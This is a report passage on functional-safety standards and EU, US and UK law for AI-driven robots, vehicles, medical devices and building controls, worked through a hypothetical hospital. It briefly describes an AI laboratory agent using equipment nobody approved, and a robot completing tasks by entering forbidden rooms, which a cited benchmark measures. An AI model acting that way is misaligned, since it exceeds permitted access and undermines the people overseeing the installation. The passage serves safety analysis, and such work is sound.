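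ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and ISO refers non-industrial users to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft therefore leaves out the people most likely to meet a humanoid, since Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the growth in humanoid shipments in 2026.

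### How rarely may a safety function fail?

Functional-safety standards apply once designers have decided that a safeguard is necessary. Many are based on IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). That standard grades safety functions by "safety integrity level" (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 2 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour for a function in frequent use, the same range as performance level d. ISO 26262 applies a similar approach to road vehicles.

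IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the next edition, does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single system, or about one failure in 114,000 years. IEC considers this rate the lowest that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Testing alone cannot establish such a figure, so the standard treats two kinds of failure separately. Random hardware failures happen when a part wears out or breaks, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of similar parts. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software and recur whenever the same conditions recur. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer claim the target rate if it has followed every requirement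 for avoiding and controlling these mistakes.

### Why a learned model does not fit

Functional safety starts from a testable specification. For the delivery robot, it might be "when the scanner detects an object within 2 metres, cut power to the wheels within 0.1 seconds". Engineers divide this into requirements for the scanner, the logic and the relay, then trace each piece of software to a requirement and test it. If the programmer forgot to handle an object that appears while the robot is turning, a reviewer can find the omission by comparing the code with the specification.

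A requirement such as "stop for people" is harder to verify when a learned model has to meet it. Developers train a model largely because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a person, so a reviewer has no line of code to compare with the requirement. A draft technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, adds that a deep-learning system is too complex to describe in full, which makes a full evaluation difficult.

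A model's errors are systematic failures. When a camera model overlooks a person in a white gown against a white wall, no part has worn out, and the model will probably overlook the next such person too. The manufacturer would therefore need a claim that depends on good specification and design, which the model lacks.

The missing specification matters because problems in specifications are a common cause of accidents even in ordinary control systems. In *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents and traced 44% of them mainly to the specification. Another 21% came from changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small and predates modern AI, but it suggests that much of functional safety depends on the early, written stage.

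A manufacturer would struggle to show that a model is safe by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, it would need about 3 million hours of testing without one, which would take a single robot 342 years. A thousand robots running day and night could do it in about four months, but the result would apply only to that version of the model in the surroundings where it was tested, such as a particular hospital.

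In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024), a specialist in system safety, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems for safety-critical use.

#### Three classes of AI

ISO/IEC published the final version of the technical report, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards, such as a decision tree small enough to read in full.
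- Class II covers AI that those standards cannot fully handle, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that would give enough assurance.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody can yet identify such methods. Today's vision-language-action models probably belong here.

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 applies to class I. It applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. The draft does not apply to class III, even in combination with TS 22440.

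IEC closed its vote on the new edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 is less advanced. The comment period for its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026 at the committee-draft stage. Unless work on TS 22440 speeds up or IEC has changed the new edition's wording since the draft, the new edition could refer manufacturers to unfinished requirements for class II.

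Buyers should also check whether a SIL certificate covers the computer, the model or the complete safety function. According to the IEC draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III, so a supplier could truthfully advertise "SIL 2" computing hardware for a model that has no route to a SIL.

### Keeping the model out of the safety function

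Designers can avoid the conflict by keeping the model out of the safety function, as runtime assurance does. TR 5469 refines this idea into six "usage levels". At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and makes decisions automatically. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that level D is workable today because designers can reduce the risk with existing measures. The model can keep learning while in service, since the safety function does not depend on it. The paper's AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread to help operators understand the situation, and its design includes a non-AI backup.

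The delivery robot might be level C, at which the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, although it may look like level D because its scanner has its own link to the brakes. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the robot once in 10,000 times. If the navigation software heads towards people ten times a day, the stop will fail about once every three years. If an update makes the software head towards people ten times as often, the stop will fail about every hundred days, even though the scanner hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore count how often the scanner intervenes.

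Car designers can make the same separation under ISO 26262. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without warning and puts the car into a safe state. The safety argument then depends on the monitor instead of the AI. A planned amendment to Europe's rail-software standard, *Railway Applications*, is more cautious, offering examples of AI in areas not critical to safety.

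This approach does not work for dangers that a simple sensor cannot detect, such as the wrong chemical. In a driverless car, recognising pedestrians is essential to safety, so designers cannot keep all the AI out of the safety function.

### Arguing safety from evidence

The other approach is to accept the model and make a safety case for the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The offshore oil, railway and nuclear industries used safety cases long before developers of driverless cars did.

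#### Hazards without a fault

The safety argument for a learned system has to cover cases where nothing breaks. For example, Exponent found no faulty part or software fault in the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 extends the analysis to hazards from a function that works correctly but inadequately.

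ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Designers look for the worst kind, those both hazardous and unknown, through analysis, simulation and driving. They can deal with the ones they find, but they can never prove that none are left. For Cruise, a person lying under the car was presumably an unknown hazard until it happened.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a newer ISO specification that addresses the evidence for the AI itself. Its draft describes the evidence needed for an assurance argument that the overall system is safe. According to *Taming Silent Failures*, the specification emphasizes processes for managing unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

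#### UL 4600 and SACE

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers products that operate without human supervision, chiefly vehicles. It centres on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must state its claims, explain its reasoning and supply evidence. An independent assessor must examine the case. The standard also lists many things the manufacturer might have overlooked, such as unusual road users or a sensor covered in mud. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led much of the drafting.

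UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of test miles or a maximum injury rate, because a figure that suits a slow shuttle might not suit a truck. This makes the standard flexible enough for new technology, but it also means two manufacturers can both conform while accepting quite different risks.

The University of York's SACE method (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2022, describes how to build a safety case in eight stages. The developers first define where the system will operate, then identify hazardous scenarios there and decide how the system should behave to stay safe. They turn that behaviour into requirements, show that the design meets them, and deal with failures that the design could introduce. The last two stages cover what happens when the system leaves its intended setting and how the developers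 verify the system.

The stage on operation outside the intended setting is particularly useful for robots, because a learned model may keep acting with high confidence in places it wasn't trained for. York's companion method for learned components, AMLAS, calls for evidence about the model's training data, testing and deployment.

#### A short safety case for the delivery robot

The hospital could write a one-page safety case for the robot's driving. All the figures here are invented. The top claim is that the robot's driving is acceptably safe for patients, staff and visitors in the main corridors, on dry floors, at up to 1 metre per second.

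| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows the main hazards | Nurses, porters and cleaners considered how the robot could hit, trap or obstruct people | Hazard list; two weeks of corridor observation |
| The robot stops before hitting someone who stands or walks in its path | The scanner covers 2 metres; a walking person and the robot together travel at most about 1.5 metres before it stops | Level d certificate for the stop; 300 tests with a dummy, some with the camera covered or the AI frozen |
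| Contact that the scanner fails to prevent causes no serious injury | A bumper cuts the power on contact, and padding limits the force | Force measurements with an adult-sized dummy |
| The robot stays within the stated setting | It stops if it loses its position, and a lock keeps it out of other wards | Tests with a wrong map and a blocked position signal |

The second claim is fairly strong. If the robot passed all 300 tests, its true success rate is at least 99% with 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That alone falls far short of level d, but the certificate covers the reliability of the parts, the tests show that the scanner points at the right area, and neither piece of evidence depends on the AI.

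The third claim has a gap because tests with an adult-sized dummy measure how hard the robot pushes, but not whether a gentle push would make an 85-year-old with a walking frame fall and break a hip. The hospital could test that with a lighter, unstable dummy. Until then, it could slow the robot down or keep it away from corridors where frail patients practise walking.

If the hospital argued that the robot would use its camera to recognise frail patients and keep its distance from them, the case would depend on the learned model. The hospital would need far more evidence than a demonstration video, including how often the model misses people who have walking frames, are in poor light or are partly hidden behind trolleys.

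#### Paper safety

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, usually written by people who want it approved. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has warned that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. Contractors had recently completed it when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractors had left over 40% of the identified hazards open, and that a general belief that the aircraft was safe after decades of flying had undermined the work. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the dangers that led to the crash.

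The hospital can reduce this problem by asking someone outside the project to look for flaws in the case. They should look for claims without evidence and for evidence that would change their mind. A case with every section filled in and no doubts from anyone deserves more suspicion than one with an admitted gap.

Neither answer is enough for every system. A simple, separate safeguard is easier to verify, so designers should use one wherever it can detect the hazard. They should rely on an argument about the model only for the hazards that remain.

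### AI in plants and buildings

Robot standards are of little use for the ventilation optimiser, which has no body of its own. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published non-binding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them.

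The agencies set out four principles. Plant operators should understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether a given use in operational technology is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

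Its advice about connections applies well to the optimiser. Suppliers' AI often runs on remote servers, and an inbound connection that lets the AI change a controller may also let in an attacker. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems lasting access to the plant. The hospital could send its temperature and pressure readings to the optimiser and have a small on-site gateway collect the suggested setpoints and pass on only those within each room's permitted range.

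The guidance also recommends asking suppliers whether their products contain AI and whether customers can disable it, which would help with the pump. Operators may also lose the skill to run a plant by hand, so someone at the hospital should occasionally practise running the ventilation without the optimiser.

The agencies focus mainly on cybersecurity. Their principles would help the hospital stop an intruder from closing a damper, but they do not specify the minimum pressure for an operating theatre or how reliable the switch that protects it must be. IEC 61508 could supply a method for setting the switch's reliability, provided the hospital treats maintaining theatre pressure as a safety function.

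### China's standard system

China published a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2026. A "standard system" is a plan for a family of standards, and most of the detailed tests have to come from the individual standards. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists the system's six priority areas as shared basic standards, computing, limbs, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

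The plan matters outside China because Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids shipped worldwide. A hospital elsewhere may buy a robot designed to these standards. The hospital would still have to ask for the test results, because including a feature in a national plan shows only an intention to standardise it.

Shaoshan Liu, who writes about robotics policy, notes that the system does not require regular reports on where robots are working or how they affect jobs. He finds similar gaps in NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. He is mainly concerned with the labour market, but the lack of such reports also makes injury rates hard to calculate.

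### Which edition?

Reviewers should check the edition before they buy a standard or accept a supplier's certificate, because several are changing.

| Document | Edition in use | Next edition or document |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | |
| ISO 12100 | 2010 | Revision under way |
| ISO 10218 | 2025 | |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026 |
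| ISO 25785-1 | None | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | Third edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Revision under way |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | TS 22440, still in draft |
| UL 4600 | 2023 (third edition) | |

ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. It can help with planning, but a supplier cannot truthfully claim that a humanoid meets it as a published standard. A new edition of a standard may also not apply to older machines. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, for example, does not apply to robots made before its publication.

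### Matching the documents to the hospital

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can cover the management of all six systems. The table shows which technical documents best fit each system and what those documents do not cover.

| System (illustration) | Best-fitting documents | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | ISO 13482 for the robot; ISO 13849-1 for the stop; SACE for the safety case | Whether the robot opens the right drawer |
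| Patient-repositioning robot | ISO 14971 and IEC 60601 | How much force a particular frail patient can bear |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10 | How to show that a learned forecast is reliable enough |
| Ventilation optimiser | CISA guidance; IEC 61508 for a pressure safeguard | Who decides that pressure is a safety function |
| Laboratory agent | ISO 10218 for the arm; CISA guidance for its connections | Permitted but wrong steps; machines the agent finds later |
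| Ventilator adviser | ISO 14971 | Whether clinicians still read the advice |

The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from pain tests on healthy adult volunteers, not frail patients, so the standard only appears to fill the gap for the repositioning robot.

Most technical standards are also written for whoever makes or installs a machine, and give less guidance to the organisation that uses it. An American series on industrial mobile robots has begun to change this with a third part, from 2026. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), it sets out users' responsibilities for operating the robots safely in their own surroundings. It is meant for industrial sites, but the hospital could borrow from it.

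The gap is larger for the laboratory agent, because ISO 10218 is written for installations that someone designs, assesses for risk and hands over. An agent that finds a centrifuge and starts using it changes the installation without anyone designing the change or assessing its risks. Separate standards for the arm and the centrifuge do not cover what the agent may do with both.

No document in the table gives a generally accepted test for the qualities the hospital's register depends on, such as how quickly a person can take over. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring these. It distinguishes what a robot can do from what it is allowed to do, since a robot can complete its task perfectly by entering a forbidden room. Its seven measures include how often a system uses a capability without permission, how long a human override takes, whether the system still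 works safely after an upgrade, and whether its records are complete. The benchmark is a research proposal, and nobody has shown that robots with good scores injure fewer people.

Perlo and colleagues consider existing rules for robots poorly suited to systems that are highly autonomous or keep learning. They favour mandatory testing and certification, along with industry-led standards to provide clarity until slower legislation arrives. The weakness of relying on voluntary standards alone is that a careless supplier can ignore them.

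### Does following them reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence on whether these frameworks and standards reduce injuries. Most of the AI-specific ones are only a few years old, and serious injuries are rare. Organisations that adopt a standard early may already have been more careful, so a lower injury rate among them would be weak evidence that the standard works.

Research on ISO 9001, an older quality-management standard, is only a rough guide to what a certificate for managing AI might achieve, because ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted it. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that did, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

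Evidence for outside checks is stronger. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection, which largely prevents careful companies from selecting themselves. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% lower injury rates and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces that were not inspected. The inspectors enforced legal requirements and could impose penalties, so the result may not apply to a voluntary standard that nobody checks.

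The case for the machine-safety standards rests more on how the safeguards work than on statistics. A scanner that cuts the power will stop an arm that would otherwise hit someone, and staff can confirm this by testing it with a dummy. No comparable test can show whether a risk committee prevents injuries.

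## What does the law require?

Unlike a voluntary standard, a law can keep a supplier's machine off the market or make the supplier pay after someone is hurt. The main laws on robots, vehicles and medical devices base their requirements on the kind of product and the job the AI does in it, and none uses the concept of an unmediated action. The strictest duties therefore don't always fall on the most dangerous system. In the European Union (EU), for example, the hypothetical hospital's ventilator adviser, which takes no physical action, will probably face stricter AI rules than its ventilation optimiser, whose commands are carried out without any check.

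### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the main EU law for robots. It will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and covers almost any powered assembly with a moving part. The exclusions include military machines, most road vehicles, and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. The research exclusion probably doesn't apply to the hospital's laboratory arm, because the arm handles patient samples all year.

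Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. It has to assess the machine's risks and reduce them in the same order as ISO 12100. It then declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. A robot put on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 doesn't have to meet the new requirements.

Some requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the operators nor the machine, even while it is learning, may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. Letting an AI agent interview a technician and then write the heater's safety limit itself would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

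Under EU law, the hospital's delivery robot is an "autonomous mobile machine", which must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. A steering failure must not make it unsafe. Where relevant, it needs a function that alerts a remote supervisor, who may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The robot must not run while that function is off, but it must perform its safety functions by itself. The EU therefore treats the supervisor as a backup. It also tells manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Mackworth's servicemen got worse at after half an hour.

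A hospital can become a manufacturer without meaning to. The definition of machinery includes several machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. If the laboratory agent combines a liquid handler, an arm and a centrifuge into one working system, the hospital may have to assess that system's risks and declare that it complies with the law.

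### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but for six categories an independent assessor called a notified body must take part, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of the six cover AI with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into machines. For a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the whole machine.

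Developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters and then sell it, so it learns nothing more in use. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a frozen model qualifies.

The testing company Intertek argues that it does. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* says that a model's adaptability matters more than when it learned. The longer version gives the example of a frozen neural network that detects faults in factory equipment. Intertek points out that the network, unlike a conventional safety system, responds to patterns that nobody programmed. Intertek sells compliance services, so it would benefit from a broad reading. It also doesn't name the experts whose interpretations it cites.

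The regulation's introductory recitals offer some support for Intertek. In them, the European Union explains that such systems need outside assessment because they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen neural network also depends on data and is opaque.

The wording favours the narrower reading. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that is still changing, and the regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour after sale. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) also describes these provisions as limits on self-learning. Another recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model seems to meet the first condition, but it is debatable whether a neural network is "programmed" in the sense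 the second requires.

The European Commission is writing a guide that may settle the matter. The guide's editors had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions by early November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding, so a court could disagree with it.

Suppose the delivery robot's maker replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a frozen model that recognises people. If it sells the camera separately, the dispute over the meaning of "self-evolving" hardly matters for now. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) explain that their makers can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards, which the EU accepts as evidence of compliance, that cover all the relevant requirements.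 No harmonised standard yet addresses AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. If the maker builds the camera into its own robot, however, the meaning of "self-evolving" may determine whether anyone outside the company examines the model. The hospital can avoid this uncertainty by making a notified body's certificate a condition of purchase.

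### Machinery leaves the AI Act's main regime

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and accuracy tests. According to Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in products is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and the product needs third-party assessment. The Act's first annex lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The Act's duties apply directly to products covered by Section A. For those covered by Section B, lawmakers have to write similar duties into the product laws.

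The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

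Until the Machinery Regulation has harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. AI that complies with them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But those standards are also late, and the EU gives the delay as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The argument for the change is that two laws covered the same machine. EUROGIP cites an anti-collision device and a camera system that detects people as examples, and explains that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. The regulation also describes the change as a simplification suited to the specific nature of machinery.

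The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees. In Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. ETUC argues that the move leaves such AI without equivalent rules until 2028, that the replacement rules may be weaker, and that standards cannot add protections the law lacks. It adds that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

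ETUC is right about the duplication. Regulation 2026/1744 itself lists provisions that let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and the AI Act already allowed a single assessment to cover both laws.

The two-year gap, however, exists mostly because the same regulation also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in every product, which had not yet started to apply, to 2 August 2028. The duties would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply in the meantime, but they include nothing comparable to the AI Act's rules on training data.

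The move creates uncertainty about what the delegated acts will contain and whether the Commission will finish them on time. The duties that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital, for example, will have that duty for a high-risk medical device but may have only the general duties of an employer for a high-risk machine.

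### A narrower "safety component"

Regulation 2026/1744 also amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the new text, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to the recitals, AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't fulfil a safety function.

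The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a change under which AI that only assists users or optimises performance avoids the high-risk duties if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A forklift maker that called its braking system "driver assistance" probably still wouldn't avoid those duties, because preventing collisions is plainly a safety purpose and a brake failure endangers people.

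### Does a steering model escape?

Duties that apply to safety functions seem not to cover a model that only steers, as long as a conventional safety controller can stop the machine. The delivery robot, whose scanner contains no AI, is built this way.

The official texts largely confirm that the robot's navigation model is not subject to the AI-specific duties. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions, and it defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure. Choosing a route isn't a protective measure. The regulation's definition of "safety components" also excludes anything the product needs in order to work, and the robot can't work without navigation.

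The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly. A steering error could endanger someone, particularly if the scanner misses them, so the model might qualify under the second part of the definition. But an AI system is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, and the robot apparently doesn't, because its AI performs no safety function. The delegated acts due by 2028 will cover only high-risk AI, so they would not apply to this model either.

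The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects whether the high-risk duties apply. If a frozen camera model doesn't count as self-evolving, the robot containing it may not need assessment by a notified body. The high-risk duties may then not apply to the model either, even though it is the only thing that stops the wheels.

Machine-safety law still applies to the delivery robot. Errors in its control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, whether or not the logic is learned, and its maker must fit detection devices. The exemption also sensibly encourages designers to keep the model out of the safety function. Its weakness is that an update to the steering model can make failed stops more frequent without giving the model a safety function.

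### Medical devices, vehicles and aircraft

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to them directly from 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B. EU authorities must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aircraft rules on AI safety components. Regulation 2026/1744 extended that duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

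The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the hospital were in the EU.

| System (illustration) | Main EU product law | High-risk AI duties from August 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | Probably not; the scanner performs the safety function |
| Patient-repositioning robot | Medical Device Regulation, plus stricter machinery requirements where they exist | Only if its risk class requires a notified body |
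| Closed-loop insulin pump | Medical Device Regulation, highest risk class | Yes |
| Ventilation optimiser | Machinery Regulation for the fans, probably not for the remote software | Probably not |
| Laboratory agent | Machinery Regulation for the equipment | Probably not |
| Ventilator adviser | Medical Device Regulation, as software | Probably |

The repositioning robot could drop a patient, but its AI would not be high-risk in law if the maker successfully argued that the robot is a kind of bed. Powered hospital beds usually fall into the lowest class of medical device, whose makers assess their own products.

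The supplier sells the optimiser to save energy, which is not a safety purpose. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in hospital ventilation, so the fewest AI-specific duties apply to the most urgent system in the hospital's queue.

The Medical Device Regulation comes closest to a rule about unmediated action. It puts "closed loop systems", in which a device's own measurements largely determine the treatment, into the highest risk class. The pump is in that class because it sets the dose from a glucose reading without a clinician's involvement. But a pump model already on sale before August 2028 does not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements until its maker significantly changes the design.

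### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely, for example with a button. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risk, its autonomy and the setting.

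The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the insulin pump, an alarm and a stop control might be enough.

Article 14 does not set a minimum reaction time or the share of errors that the overseer must catch. A manufacturer could give the repositioning robot a large red button and a good manual and still leave the nurse too little time to press the button. A regulator could object that the robot is not "effectively overseen", but would need evidence like the mannequin test ("Can a person check the command in time?").

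### Who pays after an injury?

Product liability law applies after someone is hurt, including by systems that the AI Act doesn't cover. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, even when a supplier runs it on a remote server, so a patient could bring a claim against the optimiser's supplier. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

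The directive makes it easier to prove a case involving a complex system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the claimant's injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The manufacturer can contest each presumption.

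These rules give suppliers a financial reason to add checks that no regulation requires. But patients won't sue over infections that nobody traces to the ventilation, so the incentive is weakest for the hazards that are hardest to detect. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and other suppliers. If the hospital carelessly used a robot that wasn't defective, the patient would normally have to rely on national negligence law.

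### The United States regulates by sector

The United States has no general federal law on AI in machines. The rules depend on the type of product and where people use it. Federal agencies must also follow OMB memorandum M-25-21 for their own AI.

#### Vehicles

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and need no approval before selling them. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none sets a general performance test for driving software. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle and require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, as it could with the Cruise taxi. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2026, would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case.

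States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits, and it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the 2023 collision. Some other states require little more than insurance and registration.

#### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale. It puts some automated insulin controllers in its middle risk class, whereas the EU puts closed-loop systems in its highest class. For a controller to qualify for the FDA's middle class, its maker must, among other things, provide clinical evidence and ensure that treatment stays safe if the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor. The FDA's rule addresses the link between the model and the machine but doesn't require anyone to approve a dose.

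Under US law, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on them. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so the ventilator adviser would probably still be a device if it analyses the patient's breathing patterns.

#### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must still keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. They must also guard dangerous machine parts. Before anyone services a machine that could start unexpectedly, they must cut the power and lock it off. This last rule matters because many of the robot deaths that Layne examined happened during maintenance.

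These rules apply whether a fixed program or a learned model controls the arm. They protect employees, so OSHA could act if the repositioning robot crushed a nurse's hand, but normally could not if it injured only the patient.

#### Weapons

The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." An operator may exercise that judgment when deciding where and for how long to activate the weapon, without approving every shot.

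Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as some supervised defences against missile attacks. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask the operator for further input. The hospital's rule is similar in that a person approves the corridors and a machine drives. But unlike that rule, the directive relies on the word "appropriate", which it gives no fixed meaning, and the department that uses the weapons also decides what is appropriate.

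### Automated driving in the UK and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, so the Act doesn't rely on a human check. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

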